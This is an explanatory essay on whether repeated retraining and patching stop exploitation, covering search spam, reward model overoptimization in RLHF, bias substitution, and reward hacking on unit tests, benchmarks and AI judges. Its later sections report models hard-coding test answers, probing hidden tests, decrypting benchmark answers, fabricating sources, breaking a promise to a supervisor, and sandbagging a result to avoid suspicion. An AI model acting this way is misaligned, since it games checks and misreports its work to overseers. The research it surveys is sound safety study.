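Google's published figures don't show how much AI chatbots have increased search spam. The number of spammy pages Google discovered each day rose from 25 billion in 2019 to 40 billion in 2020, before chatbots were widely available, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Webspam Report 2020*. Over a similar period, Google reported cutting automatically generated and copied spam by more than 80 percent. Its report for 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, doesn't give a daily count.

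Spammers have a new target now that search engines and chatbots write answers that cite web pages. Companies pay to place articles where an AI system might cite them, a service known as generative engine optimization. *GEOHunter* (2026) examined a network that sells this service, using 50 AI answers to questions about whether two of the network's clients were reliable. Articles defending the clients appeared as sources in 5 of the 25 answers about a stock-advice company and 4 of the 25 about a face-mask company. Still, 19 of the answers about the stock-advice company mentioned a regulatory penalty.

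These campaigns can last for years. Among 111 clients in niche markets with at least fifty placed articles each, the median time from first article to last was 862 days. Across all niche clients, the median gap between repeat campaigns was 64.5 days. Clients may have been renewing an effect that wore off, or they may just have been advertising regularly. Google also makes changes often. *User First Intelligence* (2026) records spam updates in both August and September.

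### How fast spam returns

The long-term effect of updates depends on how much spam each one removes and how much returns before the next. Suppose every update removes 40 percent of spam. If the remaining spam grows by half before the next update, the total falls by 10 percent per round and is 41 percent lower after five rounds, which is slow convergence. If the remaining spam grows by two-thirds, the total returns to its previous level each time, which is cycling. If it grows by 70 percent, the total increases by 2 percent per round, even though every update looks successful when released.

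To tell these apart, someone would need to measure spam the same way just before each update, over many updates. Google has reported since 2019 that more than 99 percent of visits from search are free of spam, but spam could rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent of visits without changing that figure. SpamBrain detected five times more spam sites in 2022 than in 2021, but that could mean either that Google missed less spam or that there was more to find.

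The evidence favours slow convergence for blatant spam. Google's measure of spam fell by more than half in the five years to 2011, and Bevendorff and colleagues found somewhat less affiliate spam in Google's results at the end of their year-long study than at the start. But Google's figure is self-reported, and the study covers only product searches over a single year. Bevendorff and colleagues thought it most likely that spam repeatedly leaves the results and returns. Their data show that it returned between updates, but not that it returned in full.

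The case that Google's updates fixed the problem is weaker for pages that are on topic but of little use. Content farms, review farms and magazines' review sections have all produced such pages, and no published measure compares their shares of search results. Google may have only relocated the problem, with one kind of site replacing another.

AI could also make spam return faster. In their retraining results, Perdomo and colleagues assume that people always respond to a given model in the same way, but spammers respond differently as their tools improve. If AI lets them replace a demoted site in a day instead of a month, updates that once reduced spam may no longer keep up with it.

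## Language models: does retraining the reward model end its exploitation?

Researchers who study language models can choose a goal they can measure, which a video site or search engine cannot do. They treat a large reward model's scores as the truth and check how far a smaller reward model's scores depart from them each time they retrain the smaller model.

### A large model in place of human raters

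Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) described this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, based on their work at OpenAI. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) stood in for human raters, because paying people for enough judgements would have cost too much. In each of 100,000 pairs of replies, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as better. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, trained policies against the proxies, and scored the policies' replies with both models. The gold score works as a held-out measure because the policy never trains on it.

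They applied optimization pressure through reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the reply selected from 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The reply selected from 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34.

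### How the gold score rises and falls

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score follows a smooth curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The values of a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The gold score rises faster when a is larger, and the proxy's errors cancel the gain sooner when b is larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

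Under the formula for reinforcement learning, training should stop when the slope, a − b − b × ln d, reaches zero, which happens at ln d = a/b − 1. With invented values of 0.6 for a and 0.2 for b, ln d is 2, so d is about 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55. The gold score at that point is b × d, or about 1.5. If training continues to a KL divergence of 403, the whole gain disappears, although the proxy score keeps rising.

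Gao and colleagues also used the formula to predict the effect of retraining. Suppose developers cover the same distance in k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score is b × d × ln k higher than it would be after a single round.

| KL divergence | Gold score with one reward model | Gold score with four reward models in turn |
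|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 55 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 144 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 403 | 0 | 5.6 |

This is an optimistic forecast for the convergence view. Retraining delays the peak and raises it, though at any distance each extra round adds less than the one before. Retraining offsets only the loss that b describes, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to extremal failure, and doesn't address regressional failure, which lowers a. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, and they expected the formula to break down when rounds became very short.

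Later work has confirmed the general pattern but qualified the fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimization appears consistently across training methods and model sizes.

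But the gold score doesn't always collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with a typical KL penalty and found that the gold score levelled off while the proxy score kept rising. By the end, between 41 and 66 percent of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in the gold score. They use the economists' term "rent" for this kind of unearned reward. Users of such a model would see it stop improving rather than get worse.

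### Why developers began to retrain

Developers were retraining reward models before anyone had measured these curves. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learned Atari video games from people's choices between clips a second or two long. When the researchers collected all the choices at the start of training, the agent playing Pong, a table tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what matters in Pong from the early clips. When the researchers collected choices throughout training instead, agents came close to the level of those trained on the game's actual score. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards in nine games and also found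 reward hacking.

Anthropic also retrained its reward models for a chatbot in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The reward models became less reliable at high scores, probably because their training data contained few very good replies. Anthropic therefore trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers compare that policy's replies, added the comparisons to its existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. It then repeated the process. Anthropic and Meta, which used a similar method for Llama 2, typically completed a round each week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

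Collecting new comparisons also increases the amount of data, so Anthropic ran a controlled test. It trained one policy with about 44,000 of the original comparisons and another with an equally large mixture of old and new ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the improvement didn't come only from having more data. But their ratings of the retrained models still didn't match the reward models' predictions. The reward models also predicted 74 percent of the original comparisons correctly, but only 67 percent of those from the newest policies. The reward model's task gets harder with each round because the replies improve and the better one is harder to identify.

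### Four rounds against a gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the same kind of loop as Anthropic but measured the results against a fixed gold model, which Anthropic didn't have. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, and their gold model 7 billion.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training. At the start of each round, the current policy generated two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. The researchers trained a new proxy on the labels, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's replies to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the proxy and the gold model. They repeated most settings eight times with different random seeds.

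After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, meaning the policy had become worse than before training. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence in every setting that restarted the policy from its original version. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each round. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

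Wolf and colleagues also varied what each round kept from the previous ones.

| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds, an equal-sized sample, or the latest only | Keeping them all worked best |
| Reward models | The latest, an average of all, or the lowest score from any | Little difference with small models |
| Policy | The original, the latest, or a blend of the two | Starting again from the original was safest |

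Keeping all the comparisons gave the fourth reward model four times as many labels as the first, which explains some of the improvement. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, so it also matters that the labels cover the policy's current behavior. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so the first reward model here, trained on 1,000, may have been unusually easy to improve.

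The most worrying result came from continuing each round from the latest policy. That policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though its reward models were trained on fresh labels. Long training had narrowed the range of replies it produced, so later rounds had little variety to learn from. Blending the latest policy with earlier versions produced steady gains on average but didn't rescue the worst runs.

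Gao and colleagues' forecast assumes that each round starts from the previous round's policy, the arrangement that failed here. But it also assumes short rounds, and Wolf and colleagues' rounds went well past the peak. Developers who want to build on the previous policy probably need to stop each round early, because a better reward model doesn't undo what the policy has already learned from a bad one.

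### What the experiment means for the three views

This is the best evidence so far for convergence, because it uses the same measure of the goal across a series of reward model replacements. It is also evidence against the strongest form of the relocation view. If each new reward model had only moved an equal loss elsewhere, the gold score would have stayed as low as before, provided the gold model could detect the moved loss.

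People who blame maximization can cite Wolf and colleagues, who compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores as well as their averages. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence. The safest recipe also limits how far the policy can go, because it discards the previous round's optimization and starts over.

There is also no theoretical guarantee that a fifth round of retraining would help. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, retraining reliably settles only if a small change to the model produces a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that this condition generally fails in RLHF, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy.

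Some exploits persist through several rounds of retraining. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a five-round experiment in which the comparisons used for training contained a bias. In each of the first three rounds, nearly all the policy's replies soon showed the bias. It grew more slowly in the fourth round, and retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth. Suppressing it also undid some of the improvement in reply quality. A developer who stopped after three rounds, when Wolf and colleagues' gains were flattening, would have concluded that retraining didn't work.

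The experiment can't test the view that the owner's aim is at fault, because it defines the aim as the gold model's score. In real training, there is also a gap between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues call the absence of this gap from their experiment the main limitation of their method. In their riddle example, the best of 30,000 replies was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. A proxy that matched this gold model perfectly would also score the pothole reply higher.

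A gold model also always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas human raters typically agree with each other 60 to 75 percent of the time. Proxies and gold models are both language models, often trained on similar text, so they may share errors that people would notice. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by averaging two gold models and checking the results with AI judges from another family, which agreed with the gold models on about 86 percent of pairs. These steps make errors specific to one model less likely to matter, but they don't address errors that all the models share.

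### From long answers to confident ones

A single gold score shows whether the total loss has fallen, but not which exploits have replaced which. The best-known exploit is length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) explains that human raters favour longer answers more than they should, and that reward models learn this bias from the raters' choices. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the average reply grew from 218 to 847 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

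*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) lists several of the many corrections developers have tried for length bias, including a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, training that divides a reply's score by its length, and a leaderboard that adjusts for length when comparing models. A simple correction can easily miss part of the bias because the relationship between length and reward isn't linear. In the 2024 study of training without a reward model, a length correction didn't relieve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

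Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied which biases replace length when long replies are penalized. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a strong reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a reply. As the penalty increased, the average reply shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 percent.

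Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a policy that has to be brief drops its qualifications first, because hedging takes words and reward models give confident replies higher scores. But confidence rose only slightly, which may not account for all the lost accuracy. Scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the correction worked.

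They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it, even if the true quality of every reply is known. The same corrected reward model can improve one policy and harm another, depending on which replies each policy tends to give. The remedy is to train a policy on the corrected reward model, then measure its true quality and several other biases, such as confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none that reported all of these measurements. The corrections may still have worked. Twelve reported better replies after training, but none of those twelve checked whether another bias had grown.

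### Were the later biases new?

After studying length, researchers turned to other features that earn undeserved reward, such as headings, bullet points and agreement with the user. Whether these were new depends on whether we mean the reward model's bias or the policy's behaviour.

The policy took time to exploit the reward model's bias toward formatting. Wang and colleagues removed headings, bold type and lists from replies, left the words unchanged, and scored them again. Under a reward model built on Qwen, a family of open models, formatting accounted for none of the unearned reward after 100 training steps but 35 percent after 600. The reward model stayed the same throughout, so the increase came from changes in the policy. They also found that three series of public models used more formatting after training on human or AI preferences.

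A test can miss a bias like this when another bias masks it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* that removing list markers lowered a reply's score by only 0.03 standard deviations and removing headings and bold type lowered it by 0.17, but removing both lowered it by 0.49, far more than the sum. A developer who tested only lists would have found almost no bias, because replies kept most of the formatting reward as long as the headings and bold type remained.

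Flattery was already present before reinforcement learning. The Qwen reward model and one built on Meta's Llama scored replies about the same whether or not they accepted a user's wrong suggestion, while the gold models scored replies that accepted it much lower. But the policies became no more likely to accept wrong suggestions during training, because neither reward model scored those replies higher. Wang and colleagues expect flattery to grow under a reward model that does score agreement higher. A length correction could also encourage flattery indirectly, by favoring shorter replies. Lamparth and colleagues found that replies endorsing someone others had judged to be at fault were about 125 characters shorter than other replies, although their length penalty didn't measurably increase flattery.

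Whether a policy exploits a flaw in the reward model also depends on the policy's ability. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against judges with deliberate biases. The policies quickly exploited nearly every bias, except in one experiment that rewarded a strict format, probably because the small policy could rarely produce that format. If so, a more capable policy trained on the same reward model may exploit a flaw that had seemed harmless.

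These cases suggest that most "new" exploits come from flaws that were already in the reward model or in the raters' choices. A correction can make an old flaw worth exploiting, as the length penalty did with confidence. Yudkowsky described this process, in which the next-best option replaces the one that was blocked. There is some hope that repeated retraining will converge, since a limited number of large flaws should eventually run out, unless retraining adds others.

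### What happens after a particular swap

Retraining can replace one flaw with another. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama reward models on the same pool of comparisons, and both were 79.8 percent accurate on new ones. Neither model could check facts, and each rewarded a different substitute for knowledge. In 97 to 100 percent of tests, policies trained against the Qwen model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies. Policies trained against the Llama model did this in only 17 to 30 percent of tests, but they left 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. A developer who switched from the Qwen model to the Llama model to stop fabrication might get a chatbot that avoids questions, and couldn't foresee this from the models' accuracy scores.

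The follow-up study tested the effect of switching reward models partway through training. The three replacements were two Qwen models trained on more comparisons and a Llama model. In all nine runs, the gold score rose over the first 30 steps compared with policies that kept the old reward model. Yet replies became longer and more heavily formatted under all three replacements. Judged by formatting alone, the switch would have looked like a failure, even though the replies had improved overall.

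Narrower edits had less predictable effects. The researchers made eight versions of a reward model that gave more or less reward for headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. With two versions that rewarded headings less and summaries more, replies became so long that 30 and 48 percent of them reached the length limit. Among the other six, the edits that reduced unearned reward most after 30 steps tended to do worst by step 200, so a short trial would have led a developer to choose the wrong edit. The later increase in unearned reward came from something other than the five features the researchers were tracking, as expected under the relocation view.

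The study also describes a way to predict some of these shifts. A developer draws about 16 replies to each prompt from the current policy and scores them with the old and new reward models. If the new model raises the scores of longer replies the most, training will probably make replies longer. The method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast, and accounted for 82 percent of the size of the changes in headings, lists and length. It can't forecast how a long run will affect the gold score, so developers can rely on it more for deciding what to watch than for choosing an edit.

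### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to train a policy against several reward models at once, in the hope that they won't all have the same flaws. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. The penalty is a multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

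An invented example shows how these differ.

| Reply | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average is higher for the second reply than for the good one, but the other two methods reject the second reply. None of the three methods catches the third reply, because the models give it similar scores.

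Coste and colleagues used a gold model and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling, taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or penalizing disagreement among them, prevented overoptimization up to 12,500 replies per prompt, the most they tested. With reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the gold score. So an ensemble lets a policy improve further before training has to stop.

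The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. Wang and colleagues note from earlier research that reward models with the same pretraining tend to make correlated errors. They tried to avoid this by combining their Qwen and Llama reward models and using the lower score, but AI judges preferred the resulting policy's replies to the original model's only 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a policy trained on the Qwen model alone. Replies also grew to 728 tokens. Both reward models overrated long replies, which may be why combining them did not correct the error. A length penalty did no better, at 60 percent.

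Better information helped more. When Wang and colleagues increased the training data from 5,000 to 80,000 comparisons, the unearned share of the proxy's gain fell from 42 to 17 percent for a policy that picked the best of 64 replies. They also checked a random 20 percent of replies during training, replacing the proxy score with the gold score and subtracting a penalty if the proxy had overrated the reply by too much. This raised the judges' preference from 67 to 71 percent. Rare checks with large penalties barely helped, even though the expected penalty was the same. This was partly because a few heavily penalized replies dominated the training. Outside the laboratory, developers have no gold model to make these checks, so they have to pay people or rely on another AI system.

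## Tests, rubrics and AI judges: do corrections keep pace with stronger models?

For some tasks, developers need neither human raters nor a gold model. A short program can compare a model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run the model's code to see whether it works. Developers call rewards based on such checks verifiable rewards. They replace a learned guess about quality with a fact about the result, so they seem a promising way to close the gap.

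### Replacing the reward model with a checker

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting its reasoning inside designated tags. The model had to write the answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the checker could find it. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had observed that models tend to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

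A checker that compares two numbers removes one source of exploits because, unlike a reward model, it doesn't extrapolate to unfamiliar replies. But it works only when someone can define a correct answer in advance, which nobody can do for a sympathetic reply or a good summary. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek therefore brought learned rewards back in the last stage of training R1, using them to score helpfulness and safety while rule-based checkers still scored reasoning.

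### How a program passes its tests without solving the task

Coding tasks usually rely on unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. In the simplest setup, a program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the task is to write a function that recognizes leap years, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2025. This program earns full reward:

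```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year == 2024
```

Developers can respond by testing the program on years it hasn't seen. The table shows what happens if they draw 100 years at random from 1601 to 2400.

| Program's rule | Three fixed tests | Years it gets right, 1601 to 2400 | Chance of passing 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 2024 is a leap year | Passes | 76% | Almost zero |
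| Every fourth year is a leap year | Passes | 99% | 47% |
| Every fourth year, except centuries not divisible by 400 | Passes | 100% | 100% |

The random tests eliminate the hard-coded answer. They often miss the honest mistake about centuries, which a designer could catch by adding a test for the year 1900. Both repairs narrow the gap between passing the tests and being correct, and neither makes another exploit more attractive unless the model can access the tests.

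Difficult tasks are more likely to teach a model to cheat. DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

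If one of eight attempts hard-codes the answers and the seven honest ones fail, the hard-coded attempt gets +2.65 and each honest one gets −0.38, so training strongly favours hard-coding. If all eight pass, each gets 0 and training doesn't favour hard-coding. A task with a faulty test that no honest program can pass is especially harmful because it rewards only exploits. Removing such tasks may help as much as hiding the tests.

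A stronger model solves more problems honestly, which removes the advantage of cheating on them, but it also finds cheats that a weaker model would have missed.

### What the published rates show

Anthropic measures this behaviour with impossible tasks. A model should report that it can't finish them, and any apparent success is an exploit. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and safety tests), gives the following rates for that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

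| Impossible tasks | Instruction to the model | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | None | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problems | Don't hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface | Don't hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model used exploits less often in all four comparisons, so exploitation doesn't simply increase with ability. It also responded better to being told not to cheat. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the interface tasks after that instruction, though this may be chance. The coding percentages are all consistent with only 40 attempts, in which case 45 and 37.5 percent would differ by three attempts.

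The figures don't show why the rate fell. Anthropic may have repaired its training environments (the tasks and checkers used to train a model) or trained the model directly to report failure. A rate of 37.5 percent is still high, even for tasks designed to elicit this behaviour.

The comparison is hard to extend back to 2025. In September of that year, Anthropic (2025) corrected the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 because its figures for impossible coding tasks were wrong. The correct figures had appeared a month earlier in an addendum about Claude Opus 4.1. A trend that starts from the original figures starts at the wrong level, and the tasks may also have changed between the 2025 and 2026 tests.

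By contrast, METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites METR's evaluation.

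In the leap-year task, for example, a model could submit a program that deliberately answers wrongly for every year before 1900. If the score drops, the hidden tests must include such a year. With enough submissions, the model could reconstruct much of the test suite without opening the file. Developers can limit submissions or withhold scores until the end, but both measures also reduce the feedback that honest programmers learn from.

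METR's result and Anthropic's can both be right. Anthropic compared its own models by counting exploits on tasks with no honest solution. METR counted the cheating it detected in its own tasks, so its figure also depends on how well it detects cheating. No one has published cheating rates across models from early 2025 to late 2026 using the same tasks and detection method, so the evidence can't show whether corrections are keeping pace across the industry.

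### Benchmarks whose answers a model can find

A test that used to work can also stop working as models become more capable. In SWE-bench Multilingual, models must fix bugs taken from the history of public software projects, so the real fixes are usually online. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, describes an agent working on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug because the copy of jq installed in the test environment already contained the fix. It inferred that someone had solved the problem and began searching for the solution instead of working one out.

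Another agent found a web page that showed the benchmark's hidden tests and reference solution. A third obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the exact error message the tests required.

Encrypting a benchmark's answers doesn't always keep a model from getting them either. BrowseComp tests whether a model can track down obscure facts online. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) relays Anthropic's report that Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, without being told, and decrypted the answers. One episode used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. These unintended solutions occurred in 0.24 percent of cases when one agent worked alone and 0.87 percent when several worked together. The rates are low, but they rose with the effort applied to the problem, as people who blame gaming on strong optimization would expect.

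Some of these leaks are easier to close than Yudkowsky's story about an AI and forbidden drugs suggests. A developer who disconnects a coding test from the internet blocks every website without listing them. That defence doesn't work for a web-browsing benchmark, because searching the web is the task. Once the benchmark's answers are public, its owner has to write new questions, and models may eventually find the answers to those too.

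### Rubrics and judges

Most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked with a unit test. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have a second language model score the answer on each item. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and a rubric gives 4 points for cooling it under running water, 2 for warning against ice, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 1 for clarity. A sound answer that omits the warning about ice scores 8 out of 10. An answer that covers all four items and then recommends spreading butter on the burn scores 10, because the rubric doesn't mention butter.

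The designer could deduct points for recommending butter, but that rule would miss many other bad home remedies. A broader rule, such as deducting points for any harmful advice, would cover them all if the judge recognizes it as harmful. The broader the rule, the more the score depends on the judge's learned opinion, which the rubric was supposed to limit.

Developers can also drop the rubric and ask the judge to give an overall score or pick the better of two answers. Such a judge can mark an answer down for butter without being told to check for it. But it can also favour long, confident or heavily formatted answers, as reward models do, and policies soon learn to exploit these biases.

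Judges that see only the finished answer also can't check how the model produced it. According to the notes on Mythos Preview, the model sometimes fabricated input data, cited sources it hadn't consulted or quietly reinterpreted a problem. A report based on invented data can satisfy every item in a rubric about clarity, structure and evidence. A judge that also reads the log of the model's actions can check whether the model opened the sources it cites. Providing the log is a better repair than rewording the rubric because it gives the judge information it lacked.

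Even then, a model may act to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues describe an episode from Anthropic's Mythos system card in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A filter that flagged implausibly good results would have missed this.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested whether models find such weaknesses through training alone. It used four training games with deliberate flaws. One had a poor proxy metric, another let the model tamper with its reward, and a third had the model evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

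### From particular exploits to pleasing the grader

Each exploit so far has been specific to one task, but repeated correction might also teach models the more general strategy of working out what the grader checks. A grader is any automated process that scores a model, including a unit test, a reward model or an AI judge. If developers keep closing individual loopholes, hard-coding works in one environment and fails in the next, but knowing what the grader checks always helps.

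Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this habit reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their tests, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

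Reward-seeking differs from exploiting a flaw. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account of the research, explains that a model might have learned to skip difficult tests automatically, without considering how it is scored. A reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards what its developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish it from a model that shares their aims.

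To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The two styles were equally good, so any difference between the copies showed whose preference the model followed.

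The researchers had to set the grader's preferences against another party's. In an early trial, they taught a model only that European law required a certain style. The model had previously learned to please OpenAI's leadership, and it adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership must support the law. Without the contrast, a model that adopted the grader's preferred style might likewise have been trying to please users.

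The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the preference changed comparatively little.

They then tested honesty by making a model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

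| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

When the late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing, it broke the promise about as often as it had before the researchers changed its beliefs. It became honest only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise less often than usual under both beliefs, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. The change in the difference between the two columns from the early version to the late one is therefore better evidence than any single percentage.

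Two checks support the method. In the first, models that the researchers had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership each favoured the expected party on short programming tasks. The second used an open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit tests. This model followed the grader much more than the original did, and the difference between copies with opposite beliefs grew from 33 to 86 percentage points. Another model, which Redwood thought had learned the habit less deeply, changed far less.

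### What the experiment leaves open

In the o3 results, grader-following increased during one training run, but we can't conclude that patching caused the increase, because nobody trained a matching model in unrepaired environments. The increase also varied between tests. The model hadn't yet had safety training, so we can't infer how often the released o3 behaves this way.

Training on verifiable rewards doesn't always have this effect, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after that stage of training, and didn't find the effect. Both results may be correct, since Olmo and o3 had different training. If so, something other than the use of verifiable rewards must determine whether the habit develops.

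Other evidence comes from models' reasoning and internal activity. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about the situation beyond the task itself as capabilities training progressed. Højmark and colleagues cite similar findings from Anthropic. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, but the Fable result suggests that the awareness was helping it score.

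### Why varied training might favour the habit

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to work out when a trait should spread in a language model. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. For a language model, attempts at a task take the place of organisms, and reward takes the place of reproductive success. A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward itself if it tends to accompany something that does. In a simulated policy, traits positively correlated with reward became more common, and negatively correlated ones became rarer.

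Suppose 20 of 100 attempts include reasoning about the grader and pass 70 percent of the time, while the others pass 50 percent of the time. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share with this reasoning rises to 26 percent after one round and 88 percent after ten. If the developers then repair the environment so that both kinds pass half the time, the share stays at 88 percent because both kinds earn the same reward. A repair may therefore stop an exploit without reducing the habit that led to it. Only a test in which pleasing the grader scores worse would reduce that habit.

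Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked this method on real training runs. Their framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

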